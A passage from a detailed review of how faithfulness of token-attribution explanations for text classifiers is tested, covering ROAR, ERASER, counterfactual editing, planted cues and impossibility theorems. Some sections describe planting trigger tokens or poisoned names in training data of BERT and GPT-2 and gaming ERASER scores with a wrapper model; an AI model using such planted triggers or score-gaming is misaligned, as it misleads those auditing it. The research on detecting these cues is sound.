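The deeper limitation is that the test involves a series of models. For the classifier that recognises "Hong Kong" only by "Kong", a correct explanation highlights "Kong". Once that word is masked, a newly trained classifier can learn to use "Hong", so plain ROAR finds no loss of accuracy. Recursive ROAR would then mask "Hong" too, and accuracy would fall, but only because the explanation method had also explained the second classifier correctly. Madsen, Meade and colleagues say that their test can judge a method for a type of model, but not an explanation of one trained model.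 *GANMEX* (2020), a paper about image explanations, goes further and describes ROAR as more of an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of a dataset.

For this reason, a ranking that ignores the model could do well. Someone could compile a list of words that go with positive or negative reviews and highlight those words in every text. Removing them would lower the accuracy of almost any retrained classifier, even if the classifier being explained relied on something else, such as the reviewer's name.

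In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) showed a related failure with images. They changed finished explanations using rules that drew on neither the model nor the data, so the changes could not add information about the model. The ROAR scores often improved anyway, and explanations with blurrier highlights tended to score better. The effect may be weaker for text, because neighbouring words resemble each other less than neighbouring pixels do.

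Madsen, Reddy and Chandar later removed the retraining from the recursive procedure. Their classifiers have already learned from masked texts, so the test can use the same classifier at every step. It masks the highest-scoring tokens, recalculates the scores on the masked text, and masks more. This measures faithfulness to one particular model and works even on a single text.

### Comparing one classifier with another

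Researchers sometimes apply one explanation method to two classifiers and call the classifier with the better faithfulness score more interpretable. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, tested this practice on BERT and RoBERTa classifiers for four tasks. They ranked each text's tokens with Integrated Gradients and replaced them with an unknown-word symbol, most important first, until the predicted label changed. If the label changes after $C$ of $N$ tokens, the text scores $1 - C/N$. A text whose label never changes scores zero. The classifier's fidelity is the average score over all texts.

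| | Film reviews | Toxic comments on Wikipedia | Toxic comments on news sites | Tweets about climate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, BERT / RoBERTa | 91.0 / 92.0 | 90.3 / 90.7 | 83.6 / 83.0 | 65.0 / 74.6 |
| Fidelity, BERT / RoBERTa | 49.1 / 45.5 | 30.4 / 11.8 | 10.3 / 5.0 | 67.8 / 72.2 |
| Label never changed, BERT / RoBERTa | 35.0% / 35.5% | 9.0% / 86.0% | 88.0% / 94.0% | 5.5% / 14.0% |

F1 is a measure of accuracy that allows for unequal numbers of examples per label. BERT and RoBERTa were almost equally accurate on the Wikipedia comments, but BERT's fidelity was more than twice RoBERTa's. RoBERTa's label stayed the same on 86 percent of the comments, no matter how many words were missing.

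About 91 percent of those comments were not toxic, and deleting words from a polite comment should not make it toxic. A classifier that keeps predicting "not toxic" is arguably working correctly, yet this measure gives it the lowest possible score. Crothers and colleagues compare the masking to an adversarial attack, an attempt to change a classifier's prediction with edits that shouldn't affect it, and point out that resistance to such attacks is usually desirable.

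One film review contains the words "The beautiful images and solemn words". Replacing "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" lowered the confidence in "positive" from 99.1 to 71.7 percent, so the explanation had plausibly found the words that mattered. Replacing two more words raised the confidence to 94.8 percent. The label never changed, and the explanation scored zero.

Crothers and colleagues still consider such measures useful for comparing explanation methods on the same classifier. This is safer because the classifier reacts to damaged text in the same way whichever method is being tested. But when the label hardly ever changes, as with the toxic comments on news sites, the comparison depends on the small minority of texts whose label does change.

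### A higher score for the same explanations

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed that a developer can raise ERASER's scores almost at will without changing a classifier's predictions on ordinary texts or the explanations of those predictions. They trained a detector to distinguish ordinary texts, highlighted words alone, and texts with the highlighted words removed, then wrapped it around an existing classifier. Ordinary texts go to the classifier as before. The wrapper outputs a confidence of 1 in the matching label when the detector detects highlighted words alone, and 0 when it detects that they have been removed.

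In their example, the original classifier is 0.7 confident that "I like this movie. The acting is great." is positive. Without the highlighted words, its confidence is 0.4, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. With the wrapper, confidence without those words is 0, so comprehensiveness rises to 0.7.

On film reviews, with the top 10 percent of words highlighted, the comprehensiveness scores changed as follows:

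| Source of the highlights | Original classifier | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Random highlights with the wrapper scored higher than LIME without it. Sufficiency changed less on these reviews, because the classifier was already 85.8 percent confident on the highlighted words alone. (Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better, which matters to anyone comparing their figures with ERASER's.)

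Subtracting one of ERASER's scores from the other shows why this is possible:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} - \text{sufficiency} = f(x_S) - f(x_{\bar S}).$$

Subtracting one score from the other cancels out the confidence on the full text. The difference then depends only on the choice of label and how the classifier responds to the two damaged texts. A developer who controls those responses controls the difference, which can be at most 1. For LIME on yes/no questions, the wrapper raised it from 0.16 to 1.00.

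The scores correctly describe the wrapped classifier, which is a different model whose confidence does collapse when those words are missing. But this means that a good score need not reflect how a model treats ordinary texts. Few developers would build such a wrapper on purpose, but the two Wikipedia classifiers in the study by Crothers and colleagues differed in a similar way without anyone intending it.

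Using a separate model to judge explanations doesn't solve the problem. EVAL-X, a metric for systems that first select some words and then classify only those words, uses an evaluator trained on randomly masked texts to detect selections that merely encode the answer. For example, a selector could highlight a full stop in every review it classifies as positive and a comma in every negative one. A second network could then recover the label perfectly from the punctuation, although punctuation had no effect on the selector's classification. Hsia and colleagues found two simple ways of encoding the label that get the best possible score from EVAL-X. DeYoung and colleagues had treated select-then-classify systems as faithful by design, because the classifier sees only the selected words. This design ensures that the classifier relies only on those words, but it doesn't show why the selector chose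 them.

### Models that read from left to right

Most current language models predict each token from the ones before it, and many have no mask token. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) proposes a test for these models that leaves no gaps in the text. A second language model, the editor, learns to fill in masked words so that the text fits a given label. The test masks the 10 percent of words that an explanation method ranks highest, and the editor replaces them to try to change the classifier's answer. If the answer doesn't change, the test masks another 10 percent, up to half of the text. The test rates the explanation method that needs the fewest masked words as the most faithful.

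The experiments used two versions of Gemma-2b, a small language model from Google. One had further training on each classification task, and the other was an ordinary instruction-following version. The probability that the model itself assigned to an edited text served as the measure of how strange the text was. An edited text counted as out-of-distribution if it was less probable than 99 percent of the original texts.

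For the instruction-following version, they report these rates on film-review sentences with three of the explanation methods:

| How the important words were replaced | Texts counted as out-of-distribution |
|---|---|
| Rewritten by an editor | 1–11% |
| Deleted | 20–81% |
| Blocked attention | 63–81% |
| Mask or unknown-word symbol | 93–100% |

Blocked attention, one of the two best rules for BERT and RoBERTa, did badly here. For the version trained on the task, almost no text counted as out-of-distribution under any rule. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that such models are less sensitive to damaged input. But they also cite evidence that training on a task makes a model forget general properties of language. If so, the model's probabilities may simply be a poor way to detect damaged text.

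With the task-trained model, the editors had to rewrite about 32 to 35 percent of a film-review sentence when the words were chosen by gradient size, 33 to 37 percent by leave-one-out, and 44 to 46 percent by KernelSHAP or at random. Delaunay's deletion test, by contrast, had favoured KernelSHAP over leave-one-out. The models, the details of the methods and the tests all differed, and neither result shows which test to trust. For the instruction-following model on news articles, no method consistently beat random choice.

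Fluent rewriting can also mislead, because an editor can turn a positive review negative by replacing a word that the classifier had ignored with "terrible". The test then identifies good places to insert new evidence, which may not be where the old evidence was. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge a similar risk, that the editor may exploit shortcuts in the classifier to change the label.

Zhao and Shan's Soft-NS and Soft-NC metrics remove tokens at random, with probabilities set by each token's score, between 0 and 1. Soft-NS uses the score as the probability of keeping a token, sets the embeddings of the other tokens to zero, and measures how close the model's output stays to the original. Soft-NC uses the score as the probability of removal and measures how far the output moves.

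Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, noticed that a method can improve its Soft-NS result by giving every word a high score, because more of the text is then kept. On film reviews with a Llama model, random scoring kept 80 words on average, while Integrated Gradients kept 18 and a method called Value Zeroing kept 8. Random scoring got 0.132 on Soft-NS, higher than any established method in the comparison.

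They correct this by raising all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average probability of keeping a token equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi.$$

For example, three words with scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 have an average of 0.37. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the scores become 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, which raises the average to 0.53 but leaves the ranking of the words unchanged. Each method gets its own $\alpha$ so that all of them keep the same expected number of words. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the curve.

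After this correction, random scores ranked last on average in the test of keeping words, with both Llama and Mistral, though no method was consistently best. Grad-ELLM, which Huang and Chan introduced in the same paper, had the best average for removing words, but they say that its design suits metrics of this kind. The methods mostly beat random scores only when the target was above 0.5, meaning that more than half of the text was left. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models needed more context or the methods had put the top words in the wrong order.

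The damaged texts are still abnormal even when the number of words is equalised. Soft-NC divides the change in output from erasing part of a text by the change from erasing all of it, so one would expect values of at most about 1. On yes/no questions, one of the two models averaged 1.9 for random scores and 2.4 for Grad-ELLM. Erasing part of the text therefore changed that model's output about twice as much as erasing all of it, which is hard to explain as a loss of information.

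### What a result should state

Sarpong and Commey report that faithfulness metrics often disagree, so that a method ranked first by one can come last by another. They propose a checklist of ten items for any study that uses explanations of this type. Applied to a text classifier, it asks for the following:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | The classifier, its training data, and whether the scores refer to a probability, log-odds or a raw score |
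| 2. Features and display | Whole words or pieces of words, and whether the scores keep their signs |
| 3. Reference | The blank or typical text that serves as the point of comparison |
| 4. Meaning of absence | The replacement rule, and how the method chooses what to remove |
| 5. Path or sampling design | For example, which groups of words the method masks |
| 6. Guarantees | Which mathematical conditions hold, such as scores that add up to the output |
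| 7. Approximation | Number of model runs, random seeds and the resulting uncertainty |
| 8. Sanity check | Whether the scores change when the model's weights or training labels are randomised |
| 9. Evidence | At least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability |
| 10. Known failures | Which known problems could affect this case |

Item 9 needs more detail. A comprehensiveness score is hard to interpret without the share of words removed, what the test replaces them with, and the score for random highlights. The classifier's confidence on a blank text also helps, as does how often its label stays the same however many words are removed. If the explanation method and the test remove words in the same way, the report should add a test that removes them differently.

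Two published comprehensiveness scores for LIME on ERASER's film reviews show why these details are needed. DeYoung and colleagues report 0.187, averaged over five shares of the text, for a classifier that combines BERT with an LSTM. Random highlights scored 0.058 in that test. Hsia and colleagues report 0.38 for the top 10 percent of words and a plain BERT classifier, where random highlights scored 0.01. LIME may have been no more faithful in the second study, despite its higher score.

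## Do these methods find a cue that is known to drive the model?

Researchers can test an explanation method by planting a cue. They alter the training data so that a chosen token decides the label, train a classifier on that data, and check that the classifier relies on the token. A faithful explanation should then rank that token first. Sarpong and Commey consider such tests important because human highlights can't establish what a model relies on. Planting a cue is also a stricter test than the search for known DNA motifs described earlier, where Carter and colleagues had to assume that the networks had learned the motifs.

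### Three planted cues

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2022), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted three kinds of cue, using made-up tokens that appeared nowhere in the original texts:

- **Single token:** "#0" gives the text label 0, and "#1" gives it label 1.
- **Token in context:** "#0" and "#1" decide the label only if another special token is also in the text.
- **Ordered pair:** "#0" and "#1" are both in the text, and whichever comes first decides the label.

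Filippova and Ebert (2022), who co-wrote the paper, give an example of an ordered pair, "zeroa" and "onea", in a blog post with the same title. The sentence "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie" gets the negative label because "zeroa" comes first. With only "zeroa" inserted, the sentence keeps its original positive label.

Bastings and colleagues used short sentences from film reviews, full film reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. They copied random texts from each dataset, inserted a cue into each copy, and set its label to match the cue. The copies made each dataset 20 percent larger. For the two-token cues, they also put one of the special tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that one token alone would not predict the label.

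They then trained LSTM and BERT classifiers and tested them on new texts that all contained the cue. Accuracy was at least 99.7 percent for every combination of dataset and cue. Classifiers trained on the original data scored 50 percent on the same texts, so nothing else in the texts indicated the label. The planted cues lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 points.

These checks show that the classifiers used the cue, but a classifier could still give some weight to the rest of the review. Bastings and colleagues therefore also tried texts in which the cue always contradicted the original label, so that it had to outweigh the rest of the review. The results were very similar.

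They scored the explanations in two ways. Let $G_i$ be the cue tokens in text $i$, $k$ their number, and $T_i$ the $k$ tokens that the explanation ranks highest. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{|T_i \cap G_i|}{k}, \qquad \text{mean rank} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{t \in G_i} \text{rank}_i(t).$$

Precision is the share of the top-ranked tokens that belong to the cue. Mean rank is how far down the list one has to read, on average, to find the whole cue. If a method ranks one token of a pair first and the other 40th, its precision on that text is 0.5 and its rank is 40.

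### Which methods found which cue

The precision scores for film reviews were as follows. "Gradient size" is the length of each token's gradient vector, which does not show whether the token raises or lowers the output.

| | Short, single token | Short, in context | Short, ordered pair | Long, single token | Long, in context | Long, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **BERT** | | | | | | |
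| Gradient size | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| **LSTM** | | | | | | |
| Gradient size | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
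| LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

Random rankings scored 0.10 or less. Here, LIME used 3,000 copies of each text and replaced words with an unknown-word symbol. Integrated Gradients started from mask tokens for BERT and unknown-word symbols for the LSTM.

No method was best for both models. Gradient size found nearly every cue in BERT, including those in the toxic comments, but usually found only one token of a pair in the LSTM. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because its layers have connections that skip over intermediate steps. Gradient times input worked well for the LSTM but poorly for BERT, even when the cue was a single token.

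The mean ranks help to explain that last failure. In the short sentences, gradient times input ranked BERT's single cue token first 29 percent of the time, yet the token's mean rank was 17. In the remaining cases it must have ranked about 23rd on average, at or near the bottom of the list. The method probably gave the token a large negative score, as if it counted against the label it had caused. Ranking by gradient size avoids this error because size has no sign.

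LIME is the only one of the four methods that removes words, and it found single tokens almost perfectly. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) also found that single words planted in 100 customer reviews had larger SHAP values than other words in a BERT classifier. But LIME's results depended on its settings. For ordered pairs in long reviews, its precision with BERT was 0.44 with 100 copies, 0.70 with 1,000 and 0.71 with 3,000. Replacing words with the unknown-word symbol usually worked better than using the mask token. Bastings and colleagues suggest that this is because BERT saw the unknown-word symbol, but not the mask token, while learning the task. Deleting words was worse on average, though not on every dataset.

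The choice of blank input affected Integrated Gradients even more. For ordered pairs in short sentences, its precision with BERT was 0.71 when it started from mask tokens, 0.31 from zeros and 0.14 from padding tokens.

All these numbers come from one training run per classifier, so small differences may be due to chance. Bastings and colleagues also didn't test leave-one-out.

### Why an ordered pair is harder

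LIME fits a sum of single-word scores, but the effect of each token in an ordered pair depends on whether the other is present. Suppose the pair raises the confidence in "negative" by 0.8 and either token alone does nothing. LIME removes words at random, so if each word has an even chance of staying, only half the copies that contain "zeroa" also contain "onea". "Zeroa" then raises the average confidence by 0.4, which is its score if all copies count equally. A single-token cue with the same effect would score 0.8. An ordinary word that always adds 0.5 would rank below the single-token cue but above both tokens of the pair.

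Leave-one-out would do better in this example because it starts from the full text, so removing either token loses the whole 0.8. But if the rest of the review is negative too, leave-one-out could miss even a single-token cue.

When LIME missed one token of a two-token cue, it often ranked that token far down the list. For the token-in-context cue in long reviews, LIME's precision with BERT was 0.77, but the mean rank was 97. Assuming at least one cue token was always in the top two, the other fell outside the top two in 46 percent of reviews, where its average rank was about 208. These reviews had roughly 240 tokens, so LIME had probably given the missed token a negative score.

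Even a perfect ranking of tokens wouldn't reveal that the order of "zeroa" and "onea" decides the label. Highlighting both tokens shows a developer that they matter, and measuring their interaction could show that they work together. The developer would still have to swap them to see the effect of their order.

### Cues made from ordinary words

A classifier doesn't have to use a planted cue, even a perfect one, if the original text also predicts the label. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) removed this alternative by changing the labels before adding the cue. They kept each example's label with probability $r$ and flipped it otherwise. A classifier that ignores the cue then has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$, so any classifier that does clearly better must be using the cue. With $r = 0.5$, the original text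 doesn't help predict the label.

In one text experiment, researchers gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. An LSTM with attention reached more than 97 percent accuracy, which it could only have done by using the articles. But the articles received 8.6 percent of the attention, hardly more than their 7.9 percent share of the words.

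Another version put the predictive articles in one half of each review and misleading ones, unrelated to the label, in the other half. When the predictive articles were in the second half, they got an average of 12 percent of the attention over 11 training runs, about the same as the misleading ones. The results varied widely between runs, although all the classifiers were more than 97 percent accurate.

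This is good evidence against reading attention weights as importance scores, but it doesn't test perturbation methods. The share may be low for the reason Bastings and Filippova described, since a neighbouring word's representation can already contain information about "the". Zhou and colleagues also tested select-then-classify models, which found the articles almost perfectly in the simple version but often included misleading articles in the other.

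Leave-one-out would probably struggle with the same dataset, because the copies of "the" in a review are interchangeable.

Zhou and colleagues tested LIME and SHAP on photographs of birds rather than text. They gave pairs of similar species random labels and added an artefact, such as a watermark or a change in brightness, to the positive images. For classifiers with more than 95 percent accuracy, nearly all of the importance should fall on the altered region. SHAP came closest of the five methods, placing 69 percent there on average, but the region already covered 40 percent of the image. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence, which was the reason for a negative prediction. The same problem is likely with text, because a method that scores the words in a review cannot show that a missing word led to the decision.

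They recommend training a similar model that must use a known feature, and checking that the chosen method highlights that feature, before using the method to explain a real model.

### Cues that nobody suspects

In the tests so far, the experimenters knew which tokens to look for, but a developer checking a new classifier usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using only images. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to X-rays and dog photographs. They counted a model as relying on the cue if adding it switched the prediction to the matching label more than 85 percent of the time. For a normal model, the figure had to be below 10 percent.

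They tested four gradient-based methods by measuring how similar each explanation was to an ideal one that highlighted only the cue. On their scale, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and above 0.75 is high. On hand X-rays, the four methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 when the cue was a tag, but only 0.13 to 0.21 when it was a blurred background. The explanations also highlighted the tag for normal models that didn't rely on it, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61, so a highlighted tag could be a false alarm.

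The evidence about unknown cues is less clear. Adebayo and colleagues compared explanations from affected and normal models on X-rays without the hospital tag, to see whether someone might notice a problem. For three of the four methods, the similarity was 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on their scale. The explanations therefore differed, but a developer with only one model couldn't make this comparison, and the difference wouldn't identify the tag as the cause.

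They also asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. One group was told about possible cues and the other was not. The median ratings were as follows:

| Explanation shown | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Model relying on a cue, not told | Model relying on a cue, told |
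|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad (averaged gradients) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV (tests concepts that people choose) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had been told about the cues and saw TCAV results gave the affected model a median rating below 3. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective for people who hadn't been told. That is a little too negative about SmoothGrad and TCAV, since uninformed people who saw those explanations rated the affected model 3 and the normal one 4. The explanations seem to have made them somewhat more suspicious, but a rating of 3 wouldn't necessarily stop anyone from using the model. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a response to the study, argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues.

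*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) tested more methods on images, checking whether each of 16 could highlight a trigger that had been planted to change a network's output. According to *EIS IV*, a blog post about the results, all but one usually matched the trigger's true outline less closely than a blank map did. The exception was a simple method from a 2013 paper by Zeiler and Fergus, presumably their occlusion test, which covers one patch of the image at a time. However, a method can highlight the trigger clearly enough for a person to notice and still score worse than a blank map because it also marks other areas.

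These image results apply only partly to text. A hospital tag is similar to a planted word, and a highlighted word may be easier to recognise than a patch of pixels. LIME explanations showed that a newsgroup classifier relied on "Posting" and "Host", so text explanations can expose a strange cue that nobody planted. A blurred background is more like writing style or sentence length, which no particular word contains. If the cue is an ordinary word, as in the beer reviews, people might see "the" highlighted and dismiss it as noise.

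*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) looks for such cues without token scores. A language model proposes patterns that might predict the label and writes a short program to test for each one. The patterns can be properties of a whole text, such as how many words two sentences share. Statistical checks then remove patterns that aren't reliably linked to a label. A language model edits each remaining pattern out of real texts while trying to preserve their meaning. If the classifier's probability for that label drops, this suggests that the classifier relied on the pattern.

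Ravuru and Srivastava report that, on pairs of sentences, BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns tested and RoBERTa on six. In this dataset, the word "never" makes the odds of a contradiction 2.86 times as high, but the difference between the models shows that such a link doesn't by itself mean a classifier uses the word. However, if a text contains more than one pattern, an edit removes several at once by default, so it may be unclear which of them mattered.

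### A password in a long prompt

In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (NeurIPS 2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues planted the cue in the prompt instead of the training data. They took a long, irrelevant text, inserted a sentence saying that the password to "the zone of Hagazin" was "Yin", and asked a language model for the password. The names were invented, so the model could only know the answer from that sentence. After confirming that it answered correctly, they measured how much of the total importance score went to the sentence, to the question and to the general instructions at the start.

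For Mistral-7B, an open language model, the shares were as follows:

| Method | Does it perturb the input? | Prompt of 1,000 tokens | Prompt of 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal score for every token | No | 7.2% | 0.7% |
| Gradient size | No | 10.2% | 1.2% |
| Gradient times input | No | 13.6% | 1.8% |
| TDD | No; it interprets internal activations as words | 13.3% | 4.4% |
| TokenSHAP | Yes; it runs the model on subsets of the tokens | 15.5% | 3.7% |
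| AtMan | Not the text; it changes attention to each token | 20.2% | 3.1% |
| AT2 | Only in training, where it learns from removals | 20.4% | 5.6% |
| Attention Bias Optimization | Not the text; it learns how to change attention | 45.3% | 15.4% |

With the 10,000-token prompt, all six existing methods gave over 94 percent of the total score to irrelevant tokens. But a method can rank every relevant token first and still give them a small share of the total. For example, if 70 relevant tokens each score 1 and 9,930 irrelevant ones each score 0.1, the relevant tokens have only 6.6 percent of the total. TokenSHAP gave relevant tokens 3.7 percent, which means that the average relevant token scored about five times as much as the average irrelevant one.

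Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that some of these rankings are useful. They removed the lowest-scoring 90 percent of tokens from long question-answering prompts. One model still answered 56 percent of the questions correctly with AT2's ranking, compared with about 82 percent when only a tenth of the tokens were removed. Its accuracy was 54.1 percent with AtMan's ranking, 65.1 percent with Attention Bias Optimization's, and 3.6 percent when every token had the same score.

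The test also assumes that the irrelevant text has no effect. The text doesn't contain the answer, but 10,000 extra tokens could still make the model less confident, and an accurate method would then give some of them a nonzero score. Zhang and colleagues could have checked this by replacing parts of the text and measuring the probability of "Yin".

Their own method, Attention Bias Optimization, adds an adjustable number $\alpha_i$, called a bias, to the attention scores for each token, using the same number in every layer. It then searches for the biases that minimise

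$$-\log p(y \mid x, \alpha) + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(\alpha_i),$$

where $y$ is the model's answer and $\sigma$ converts each bias into a number between 0 and 1. The first term rewards biases that make the answer more likely, and the second penalises high biases, so only tokens that help should keep them. Each token's score is its final bias. The search takes 50 to 200 steps per explanation and needs access to the inside of the model.

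The idea came from prompts with three contradictory passwords. The model answered with the first one by default, but increasing its attention to the second raised that password's probability from about 14 to 40 percent and changed the answer.

A high bias shows that more attention to a token would make the answer more likely, but it doesn't prove that the model originally relied on that token. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a model got a maths problem wrong because it overlooked the word "remaining", then got it right when they manually increased its attention to that word. The extra attention had a large effect because the model had made too little use of the word before. Attention Bias Optimization is clearly better on the password test, but even there it gives about 85 percent of the total to irrelevant tokens when the prompt is long.

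### Are planted cues too simple?

A made-up token that always decides the label is unlike most shortcuts in real data. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) criticise earlier studies for using such extreme cases. They instead planted actors' names in film reviews, one actor's only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. The names appeared in about 0.3 percent of the training reviews, roughly 72 texts.

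This was enough to affect GPT-2, a small language model trained to classify the reviews. Its accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84 percent with the original names to 54 percent with the "negative" actor's name, and its accuracy on negative reviews fell from 70 to 33 percent with the "positive" actor's name. When the names were in 1 percent of the training reviews, GPT-2 misclassified every review that contained the wrong actor's name. Accuracy still fell by 4 points when a name was in 0.1 percent of the reviews and matched the label only 80 percent of the time.

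More natural cues make it harder to identify the correct explanation. At 0.3 percent, GPT-2 still classified many reviews correctly despite a misleading name, so the name shouldn't necessarily rank first in every review. The artificial cues used by Bastings and colleagues avoid this uncertainty because they nearly always determine the label. *AttributionLab* (2023) similarly defends artificial tests, which may look primitive, because they let researchers examine a method under controlled conditions before anyone relies on it.

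A method that can't find an obvious cue shouldn't be trusted to find a subtle one without other evidence. This argument is convincing as long as the tests resemble the intended use. Gradient times input failed with BERT but worked well with the LSTM, so its failure shouldn't count against it for every model. A cue that looks simple to people can also be hard for a particular method to find. The repeated articles in the beer reviews are obvious once someone points them out, but they are harder for leave-one-out to detect than one unusual word. Passing a test with a planted cue is weaker evidence than failing one, since real shortcuts may involve style, missing words or combinations that the test didn't include.

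Peter Hase gave a mostly negative assessment of saliency maps in an interview with Filan, *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization*. He recalled that researchers were excited about the maps around 2015 and 2016, partly because the pictures looked good, but said the methods have since had "a bit of a fall from grace". Most did not prove useful in studies with people, and theoretical work showed that some popular ones can do no better than random guessing in certain settings. Hase sees a growing need for tests in which researchers secretly know what a model is doing and check whether a method can find it.

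This is one researcher's view of a large field. It fits the user study by Adebayo and colleagues better than it fits the best results for text, where gradient size found nearly all of the planted cues in BERT and LIME found nearly all of the single-token cues.

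## What does theory say an input explanation cannot establish?

A theorem can show that a whole family of methods must fail on some classifiers, however carefully people use them, whereas a test with a planted cue shows only how a method performs on one classifier. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves results of this kind for Shapley values and Integrated Gradients. Their scores are not guaranteed to beat random guessing on some simple questions about a model, such as whether its output would rise or fall if one feature increased slightly.

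### Complete and linear methods

The theorems apply to methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores $\phi_j$ add up to the difference between the model's output on the input $x$ and its average output on some reference inputs:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\, f(X).$$

The reference distribution $\mu$ can be the training data or a single blank input. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of one function per feature, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, each feature $j$ gets the score it would get if $f_j$ were the whole model.

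Shapley values and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME don't, so the theorems don't cover them. Leave-one-out isn't complete either. In the review with "awful" and "terrible", each word scored 0, although masking both lowered the confidence by 0.85.

A small function shows why the proof works. Suppose a model reads a single number $t$. The input has $t = 1$ and the blank has $t = 0$. With only one feature, completeness fixes its score at $f(1) - f(0)$. Here are three models made of straight lines between the points shown:

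| Model | Output at 0 (blank) | Output at 0.8 | Output at 1 (input) | Output at 1.2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Flat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Falling | 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |

The feature's score is 1 in all three models, but a small increase in $t$ raises the output of one, lowers the output of another and has no effect on the third. The score can also change while the behaviour near the input stays the same. If the model whose output rises had an output of −5 on the blank, the score would be 6, but its outputs for $t$ between 0.8 and 1.2 could stay the same.

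For a model with many features, Bilodeau and colleagues build one such function per feature and add them up. Linearity then lets them set each feature's score separately, so they can construct a model with any chosen behaviour near the input and any chosen score.

This requires a class of models that can behave in the chosen way near the input and differently elsewhere, as common neural networks can. A linear model responds to changes in the same way everywhere, so its scores do reveal how it responds. The reference inputs must also include values outside the neighbourhood in question, such as the blank at 0.

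The theorem itself is about someone who sees only the scores and has to decide between two possible behaviours, $g_0$ and $g_1$, for changes of at most $\delta$ in one feature. Take any decision rule. Its specificity is its lowest probability of answering correctly over all models that behave like $g_0$, and its sensitivity is the same for $g_1$. Then

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

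Tossing a coin and ignoring the scores gives $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$.

### How much the theorems matter in practice

Both quantities are worst cases, so the theorem doesn't show that scores mislead people about typical models. Bilodeau and colleagues give two further kinds of evidence. In one, they consider curves of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a bell curve, and check whether the score has the same sign as the slope at $x = 1$. The signs differ for more than a quarter of the curves when the reference values average zero (a condition the published proof uses but doesn't state) and their $n$th powers average between a half and 1.

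They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They used each explanation method to infer whether increasing a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to small changes in that feature. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images.

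None of these datasets contained text, and the proof assumes features that vary continuously, such as the numbers in an embedding. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof extends to discrete features with more than a few values. A word that is either present or masked has only two values, but the same problem can occur. The two classifiers described earlier had identical Shapley values for "not bad", with −0.4 for "bad", but deleting "bad" lowers the log-odds of "positive" by 1.2 in one and raises them by 0.4 in the other.

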